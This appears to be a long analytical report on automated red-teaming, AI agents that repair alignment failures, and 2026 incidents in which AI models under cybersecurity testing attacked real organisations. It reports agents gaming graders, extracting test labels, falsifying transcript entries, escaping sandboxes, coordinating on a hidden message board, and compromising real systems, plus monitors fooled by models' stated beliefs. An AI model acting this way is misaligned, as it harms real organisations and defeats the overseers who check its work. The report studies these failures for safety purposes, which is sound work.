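In cybersecurity, Anvil must get a protected model to carry out an entire attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers, which is harder than extracting a dangerous answer. One benchmark, ExploitBench V8, has 41 tasks based on old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Anvil got the protected Claude Opus 5 through the great majority of the tasks in four such benchmarks. The safeguards slowed it down. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without them and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and they raised the cost of an attack at most 28-fold. That could well make an attack impractical for a person typing by hand, but the average of about 2,800 messages per task on the hardest benchmark is not much of an obstacle for an automated attacker.

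Anthropic also invited outside experts to try six tasks against four versions of its models, or 24 combinations. They attempted 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic then examined the records of the attacks and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Those nine didn't count because Anthropic's definition of success required the protected model to complete every step itself. This left two successes and lowered the experts' success rate from 50% to 9%. By the same definition, Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

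Anyone who read only the experts' totals would have badly misjudged how well the safeguards held up. The nine rejected results are still useful, because a real attacker has no reason to respect the definition and would give the easy steps to Claude and the forbidden ones to a model that doesn't refuse. The safeguards held if the unprotected model did everything difficult, but if Claude did the difficult part and the other model only ran the code, they failed in a way the test wasn't designed to count. A program that applies the definition would discard both cases, so someone has to read the records to tell them apart.

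智东西 attributes the check to Anthropic but doesn't specify whether a person or a model carried it out. If a person did, this is a good example of human review correcting a headline figure. If Claude did, it suggests instead that a model can do at least some interpretation. A current model could probably determine reliably whether a second model wrote the code, since that is a fairly simple question of fact, but what the nine cases imply about real attackers is harder to judge.

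Anthropic has been more explicit about how people and Claude divided the checking in a different project, where Claude searched for flaws in software. Claude criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and reordered them by priority. In the first round, Anthropic's own security researchers validated every flaw and wrote the fixes by hand. Anthropic brought in outside researchers as the number of flaws grew.

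Anthropic intends to automate more of this kind of reading. In its current roadmap, it aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates misuse of its products "with minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks (Anthropic, 2026). These investigations concern real users rather than test results, but they also involve working out from long records what somebody was trying to do.

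### Improving a classifier with Anvil

Anthropic's third area of testing was a classifier meant to stop users from extracting a model's private reasoning. The tests used mathematics, science and programming problems, and a leak counted only if it was complete enough to pass a set threshold.

Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. The experts took a little over 27 hours, or roughly one second per request, so they must have sent most of them by program. The comparison is therefore between people running scripts and Claude choosing each request based on the last reply. The ratio of 235 to one also depends on a single first success on each side, so luck can change it a great deal. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had used as many requests as the experts needed for one leak, which is a more reliable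 figure.

Unlike in biology, human testers eventually found leaks about as severe as Anvil's worst, but Anvil did better on efficiency and breadth.

Anthropic then used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifier. Its researchers assembled a library of 79 sessions, each of which pairs a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, an evaluation takes three hours instead of about a day and still ranks the versions in the same order. Because the library contains only strategies that have already been found, it can show that a new version handles those better, but Anthropic still needs open-ended attacks to learn what else might work.

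Anthropic measured progress by replaying fixed attacks, letting Anvil adapt to each version, and tracking how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real traffic.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
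| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifier improved much more against fixed attacks than against an attacker that adapts. It went from missing almost a third of the fixed attacks to missing one in 250. An adaptive attacker needs three to three and a half times as many requests to beat the newer versions, which is a real gain but far from a solution. The published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked showed the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

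The fixed-attack figure also doesn't measure over-blocking, so a classifier that blocked every student who asked a model to show its working would score very well.

The real-traffic figures are the most valuable because they come from people whom Anthropic did not choose or instruct. They are also the hardest to credit to Anvil, because Anthropic says it made other improvements to its protections over the same period. It can report only that better results in Anvil's tests coincided with fewer successful attacks in practice. The 0% for Fable 5.1 presumably covers only the attempts Anthropic could recognise. On Opus 5, about one attempt in 12 still succeeded. Some of those successful attempts may use strategies missing from the library of 79 sessions, and reading them would be a direct way to check.

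## AI agents that diagnose and repair safety failures

GPT-Red and Anvil find attacks, but neither has to work out why an attack succeeded. During 2026 several small teams, most of them connected with Anthropic, built AI agents that do more of the interpretation. These agents propose an explanation for a failure, design a repair, test it and record what they did. If they do this well, the case for having people interpret red-team results is much weaker.

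### From one bad answer to a retrained model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an Automated Alignment Agent, where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. The agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour. A model breaks the example down and drafts a hypothesis, meaning a category of requests likely to cause the same failure. The agent forms new hypotheses by making one or two changes to the topic or structure of an old one. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 similar harmless ones, then measures how often the target model mishandles the harmful requests and overreacts to the harmless ones. It considers all earlier results before proposing the next batch of hypotheses, and after ten rounds it has 50 to 60.

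After seeing the Faroese answer about poisonous gas, A3 might ask about other poisons in Faroese and then about gas in Icelandic, much as a careful tester would by hand.

About a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen because they differ markedly from the rest, are kept out of training and used as a holdout test. The agent divides the examples from the other hypotheses between training and validation. It then fine-tunes the target model on good answers, mixed with ordinary training material so that the model keeps its other abilities. Over 30 attempts, it adjusts the mixture and the training settings, using a log of every earlier hypothesis and training run. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as few overreactions as possible.

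Zhang and colleagues tested A3 on three kinds of failure in Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model: sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), political bias, and nested jailbreaks, which combine several simple jailbreaks in one request. On A3's own tests, the repaired model beat the original, versions trained on random mixtures of the same data, and two much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For nested jailbreaks, the team also tried a simpler method that generated ten times as many prompts as it needed and trained on the most damaging tenth. That left a failure rate of 12.7% on the holdout test.

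The repaired model failed 5.3% of the holdout test for sycophancy, just above the target. Its sycophancy rate on a benchmark from other researchers fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that A3's hypotheses covered only part of what other people mean by sycophancy. The model's score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and its general ability barely changed.

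Results were weaker on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which easily lost its other skills during training. The agent had to devote 85% of the training mixture to ordinary material, and sycophancy fell by little more than two percentage points.

A3's hypotheses describe where a model fails, which is useful but only part of a diagnosis. Its repairs all act on the model, through training or prompting. If the Faroese failure came from the English-only filter, A3 would probably pass its holdout test and leave the filter unchanged.

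### Ten failures and 1,601 proposed repairs

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents much more freedom, letting them invent their own training methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten failures, four other agents surveyed the literature, and then five researcher agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, had a monitoring model approve the code, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see.

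Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so moving a model from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, counted as 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win by doing well on just one. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

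The agents never saw the holdout benchmark, which the operating system kept out of their reach.

| Failure | Improvement by the best method | What was new in the holdout test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
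| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises over several turns |

The percentages come from the benchmarks the agents were optimising. Anthropic's summary gives 85% for deception, which is an average over several runs.

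The top method also beat the untrained model on the holdout test for all ten failures. The team then checked selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates difficult conversations and a judge model scores the target's behaviour. The repaired models did better on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The average was 8.6 hours for the four failures where at least one human idea helped without damaging the model's abilities.

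Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, excluding GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 plus the GPUs, while one human idea could cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

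The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 training examples that achieved 65% of the possible improvement, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Both figures come from the Petri audit that Sonnet was optimising for, which probably inflates its result. Still, the result suggests that the approach isn't limited to very small models.

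### How agents gamed their tests

An earlier experiment shows why the August team used so many monitors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's unreliable labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

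That score was for judging chat responses. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on programming worse. In Anthropic's production training system, one of the leading ideas produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which AI model had written a solution and how often that model was right. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking the score. Wen and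 colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others.

A holdout test did not reliably expose these tricks. The team had prepared test questions from different sources or at different levels of difficulty, but in mathematics and programming the shortcuts worked on those too, so someone had to look at how a method worked. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, and concludes that humans need to inspect the methods of automated research as well as its results. Inspection can be quick. Anyone who reads "choose the most common answer" can see that it has nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher, and Wen and colleagues found checking the agents' solutions much quicker than inventing their own.

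By August, AI models were doing most of this inspection. One monitor read each method's code before training, and others read the full record of the agent's work afterwards, including its reasoning. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. None of the 39 cases produced a winning method.

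The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because the agents tended to write down their intentions, but warns that future models may not. The monitors also benefited from earlier human work. Anthropic says it built the check after learning that Claude could steal test labels and pick out lucky results, both of which surprised the researchers in the April experiment.

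### What a passed holdout test establishes

A small experiment from November shows a holdout test working as intended. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) took a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B altered to rarely refuse anything. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to make it safe again without making it useless, which they call blue-teaming. The agent had 12 hours and could use 338 development questions as often as it liked. They held back another 337 questions until it had chosen its final version. Another GPT model graded every answer three times.

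| Holdout result | Official Gemma | Altered version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with harmful requests | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Refused harmless requests | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The repaired model gave harmful help less often than Google's official model. But Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points on any increase in refusals of harmless requests, and the repaired model met that limit in development but exceeded it on the holdout questions. The combined score would have hidden this, since it was far higher than the official model's.

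Both sets of questions came from the same two public collections, so the holdout could show only that the agent had not tailored its repair to 338 particular questions. The holdout also had no questions on biology or medicine, which the experimenters left out to avoid triggering safeguards.

The August holdouts were more demanding because they changed the subject or the setting, but by design they still tested the same mechanism. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because someone has told it to, and they wanted to know whether a repair for one kind of lying worked in new situations, not whether it also fixed the other. This is sensible, but passing the test does not mean that the model has stopped deceiving people in general.

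Even within one kind of failure, the result can depend on which test the researchers hold back. In a side experiment on prompt injection, agents optimised for a single benchmark and achieved 71% of the possible improvement. The winning method achieved 69% on the official holdout, but 2% and minus 12% on two other unseen prompt-injection benchmarks. A team with only the official holdout would have concluded that the repair generalised. Chen and colleagues address this by optimising for several benchmarks at once, as they did in the main study.

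A holdout for the original failure also doesn't measure the repair's side effects, so someone has to guess which ones to look for. In a separate run on a larger model, agents tried to fix ten failures together. The highest-scoring repair scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but it made the model safer partly by making it refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a check, which rejected the repair.

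In the main study, the check missed another side effect. All ten winning models became worse at following instructions, with scores falling by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every model passed because the check used so few test questions that only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points would have counted as clear damage. Any one of these declines could be chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't. A person comparing the ten results, which Chen and colleagues report in an appendix, would easily notice the pattern, but a program that judges each model separately can't detect it.

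Some side effects appear only under conditions that nobody would think to test without knowing where the problem came from. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on data that included insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis. When insecure code made up 20% of the data and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, the model gave bad answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as Python code.

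The team also tried a repair closer to A3's. They trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations. This worked much better, but the model still gave bad answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times as often as without it. A developer would know to test coding formats after learning that insecure code had caused the problem, but would have no reason to after learning only that the model had passed its holdout. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so screening is not a complete safeguard either.

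### Whether the written explanation is right

In the August study, agents had to explain their methods before seeing any results, and could not revise the explanation afterwards. The winning paper on deception argues that the model has the correct information but reports something else under pressure. Its repair uses pairs of otherwise identical examples, one with a true statement and one with a false statement. The model should then learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user adds.

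This explanation is clear and may well be correct. The holdout result shows that the model deceives less, but the other training examples could have caused all of that change, with the pairs contributing nothing. Retraining without the pairs would test this, but the agents had little incentive to do it because they were competing to raise a score.

The best human proposal for the same failure made a similar diagnosis and cited more direct evidence. In an earlier experiment on the same model, researchers recorded its internal activity as it answered a neutral question, then copied that activity into the model as it processed a question that put it under pressure. Its resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%. That experiment changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, whereas a holdout test checks only whether the whole repair worked.

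Scores are also a poor way to choose between explanations. When Chen and colleagues ran Petri on several of the deception methods, one from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. If those two methods rest on different ideas about why the model deceives, the result supports both equally. A written hypothesis and a passed holdout test are therefore good evidence that a repair works on similar cases, but only weak evidence that any person or AI understands the failure.

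Agents can help provide stronger evidence if someone asks them to. Chen and colleagues had agents rerun the search under different restrictions to test whether their sycophancy repairs depended more on the training data or on the training objective, which defines what the model learns to do with the data. Agents limited to imitating example answers achieved 4.5% of the possible improvement, even when they could create any data they liked. When they could also train the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, they achieved 18.7%, and with no restrictions they achieved 26.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the objective. The experiment covered one failure with one run per condition, but agents tried at least 150 methods in each run, which few human teams would have the patience to do.

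The best argument for these systems is that they leave a much fuller record than people usually do. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers tend to publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed, while agents record every failed attempt by default. A human team with two days before a release might fix the Faroese problem and write one line about it, whereas A3 would record dozens of hypotheses, the failure rate for each, and the settings of every training run. An engineer who later suspected the filter could search that log for failures that depended on language.

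A fuller record does not settle what the results mean. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that interpreting results is one of the hardest parts of alignment research to check, because there is no clear standard for a right answer and human judgement is often wrong in consistent ways. They expect agents trained on human approval to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. They also warn that agents built from the same model may share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the August study, Claude models proposed the repairs, approved the code, conducted the audits and looked for cheating.

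Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate because a benchmark score, rather than a fallible person's judgment, determines whether a repair works. That is a fair answer about scoring, but it doesn't cover which benchmarks to use or how much a higher score should reassure anyone. People made both decisions in this study, and before accepting a benchmark they read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses to it.

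The agents' papers exist partly because nobody could rerun so many methods to inspect them. Reading the papers is more realistic. At ten minutes each, one person could read all 1,601 in about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A team short on time could start with the ten winners and the 39 cases of cheating.

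## Test transcripts that went unread

A large AI company's tests now produce more transcripts than anyone could read. Each test run leaves one, a full record of what the model read, wrote and did, and Anthropic has hundreds of millions of them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic learned from its transcripts that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during safety tests. The earliest case was seven months old, and Anthropic searched for such cases only because something similar had happened at OpenAI.

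### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The models were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw and targeted Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold material that would help them pass the benchmark. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity.

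OpenAI then let three outside researchers into the company for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

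OpenAI first said that the models had fixated on finding a solution and had taken the answers from Hugging Face's database. From the transcripts, METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret answer to any task. They held back because they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the answer the wrong way.

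As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a grader. The agents could have submitted their answers and received a perfect score, and the score would not have revealed the cheating. Someone who knew the benchmark well might still have found a perfect score suspicious, because the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

An earlier warning had come on June 26, when an agent gained administrator access to the internal service that supplies software packages to OpenAI's agents. It noted in its reasoning that other agents were using the service as a bulletin board. On July 4 the agents' heavy use caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, dealt with the flaw behind the administrator access, and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on July 7. By the next day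 agents were leaving one another messages again.

OpenAI's staff may have missed the bulletin board or judged it unimportant. Either way, they fixed the access problem and left the agents able to communicate.

### Three incidents in two days

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on Thursday, July 23. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By Friday, the company had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April.

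All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems after losing contact with its assigned target.

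The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and the company found it within two days of looking for it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's automated monitoring before July focused on its internal coding agents and training environments. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The largest gap was in evaluations run by outside partners.

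Testing the network connection could have revealed this fault with far less work than reading transcripts, and Anthropic now asks its partners to do so before every evaluation. But that test would not have helped at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

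### How much reading would have been enough

If Anthropic had asked people to read a random fraction *f* of the 141,006 runs, the readers would have missed any given affected run with a probability of 1 − *f*. They would have missed all six with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^6, so their chance of finding at least one would have been about 1 − (1 − *f*)^6.

Finding one incident would probably have prompted a search for others. Without that search, finding all three would have been much harder, because two of them each occurred in a single run. The chance of finding all three is *f*² × (1 − (1 − *f*)^4).

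| Share read | Runs read | Hours, at five minutes each | Chance of finding at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 118 | 6% | Almost none |
| 10% | 14,101 | 1,175 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39.3% | 55,400 | 4,600 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | 137,500 | 11,500 | Almost certain | 95% |

One person would have had to read transcripts for about two and a half years to have a 95% chance of finding anything. Even then, they would have had only a 39% chance of coming across the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

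Five minutes is also optimistic, because each affected run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model. The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions, and reading it at ten seconds per action would take more than five hours. A skim might have been enough there, because the model reached the internet at action 30 and by action 82 was reasoning about whether its plan would be acceptable on the real internet. The same skim would have missed the problem with the research model, which worked on its assigned target for the first 471 actions.

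Reading transcripts at random works much better when failures are common. At the UK institute, where nine of 43 runs went wrong, reading ten at random would have given a 93% chance of seeing at least one failure. A small team can learn a good deal about a model's usual faults from a few dozen transcripts, but it can't rule out a fault that appears six times in 141,006.

Reviewers could start with the longest runs, or those in which the target went offline, rather than choose transcripts at random. That would considerably improve the odds of finding a problem, but only if someone had already guessed what kind of run tends to go wrong.

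### A wider search

The July review had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and it missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering material for METR, which has agreed to investigate these incidents independently. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's routine monitoring had not caught this incident or the first three. A preliminary assessment found it no worse than the others.

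Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents working under other agents. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

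The first stage removed 98% of the material, but reading the remaining 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would still have taken about 767,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 400 full-time workers. Seven of the 481 million runs were affected, about one in 69 million, so no plausible amount of random human reading would have found them. Automation didn't replace human readers here, because people couldn't have done this job by hand.

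The result is reassuring about one kind of failure. The first stage would have filtered out any misbehavior that left no sign of internet access, and finding it would take a different search. Anthropic ran this search because, after July, it knew what to look for.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* raises a problem for regulators. Legal duties to report an AI incident begin when a company knows about it, so a company that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. Almost no other developer could afford a search on the scale of Anthropic's.

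### What the models wrote and what they did

Finding the transcripts took two days, but interpreting them took much longer, and Anthropic's first interpretation was partly wrong. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, which supported this interpretation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

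Its researchers had meanwhile run experiments on the transcripts. In one, they showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

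In another experiment, the researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, changed the evidence it saw, and let it continue many times. Clearer signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. When the model was told explicitly in the evidence that the target was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

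These replays are much stronger evidence than the transcript alone. A careful reader of the transcript could have suspected the model of making excuses or accepted its explanation, as Anthropic did in July. Changing the evidence in the replays showed that the model's stated doubts had little influence on what it did. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found hints of unspoken doubts, but it considers that result inconclusive.

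The experiments also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account. The research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism because that model was the newest of the three. When the researchers replayed the transcript from that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its original decision looks at least partly like luck.

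The three models seem to need different repairs:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.
- The research model had no approved way to abandon a broken exercise. When the instructions offered one, it quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.
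- Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Clearer instructions at the start of a long run would therefore probably not be enough.

A program that recorded only "attacked a real system" would have put Opus 4.7, the research model, and Mythos 5 in the same category. Anthropic now asks testers to state which targets are allowed, confirm that each exercise can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. The first two measures fit Opus 4.7 and the research model quite well, and the third matters most for Mythos 5.

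Anthropic could not trace the problem to a single root cause in training. Its tests before release hadn't revealed the problem either, because none had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. In a simulated test Anthropic has since built to do this, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could take such actions less often on the real internet.

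### Mistakes by AI readers

METR's team could not read its 1,300 very long transcripts. It gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits over the investigation, and received well over a thousand pages of reports. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

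A slanted summary is harder to catch than errors like these, which people can usually find by returning to the data. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI reader to review the episode, the second reader suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

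GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have completed such an investigation in the time available without AI.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tools. It tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably.

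The search of 481 million transcripts also found the Mythos 5 run, perhaps because it started with network addresses instead of the model's explanation. A developer would be wise to have AI readers check what a model did before they consider its stated reasons. Records of actions can also be unreliable. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The agents were trying to fool the grader they imagined was reading. The falsifications METR found were small trials and easy to spot, and it found no case of an agent successfully editing its log afterwards.

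Judge models also produced many of the percentages in Anthropic's experiments. The researchers designed these judges and read the answers they flagged, but could not check every verdict. They trust comparisons between conditions more than single rates, because a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. By that standard, the rise from 11% to 88% is more reliable than the finding that Mythos 5 recognised real evidence in only 1% of its actions.

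Human review also failed at Anthropic. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, and a person had to decide what to do about each. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for faults such as tasks a model could pass by cheating.

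Two months before the freeze, Anthropic's staff had caught a problem of this kind early by looking closely at a model's output. During the training of Mythos Preview, they noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits.

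## Automation in security operations centres

Companies had more security records than their staff could read long before AI developers had hundreds of millions of transcripts. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to alerts. Its analysts can process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are real intrusions, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). SOCs have been automating this work for years, so they offer some evidence of what happens when people let software read warnings first.

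### How an alert becomes an investigation

Detection tools raise an alert when activity matches a rule, such as a laptop contacting an address that criminals have used before. Central software gathers the alerts and logs from across the organisation. A first-tier analyst then triages an alert by finding out which machine and person it concerns, deciding whether the activity is harmless, and closing or escalating the alert. More experienced analysts investigate the escalated cases and work out how far an intruder has got. Many security operations centres write the expected steps for each kind of alert into a playbook.

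Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about security alarms for *99% False Positives* (2022), shortly before language models arrived in SOCs. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false. In most of those alarms, the software had correctly matched activity to a rule, but the activity had an innocent explanation. Analysts called these benign triggers. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name included the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Every sale set off an alarm, and the analysts felt they couldn't turn the rule off. At another SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic before discovering that the networking team, who sat next to them, had installed a new security tool without telling them.

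A beginner who knew what the customer sold could have explained the furniture alarm at least as well as an expert on attacks. Much of what analysts contribute is local knowledge like this, which organisations rarely write down.

### Scripts, assistants and agents

SOCs first automated their responses to familiar alerts. A script follows the playbook and locks an account or blocks an address when certain conditions are met. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most SOCs avoided automated decisions that could disrupt the business because they didn't trust the alarms enough.

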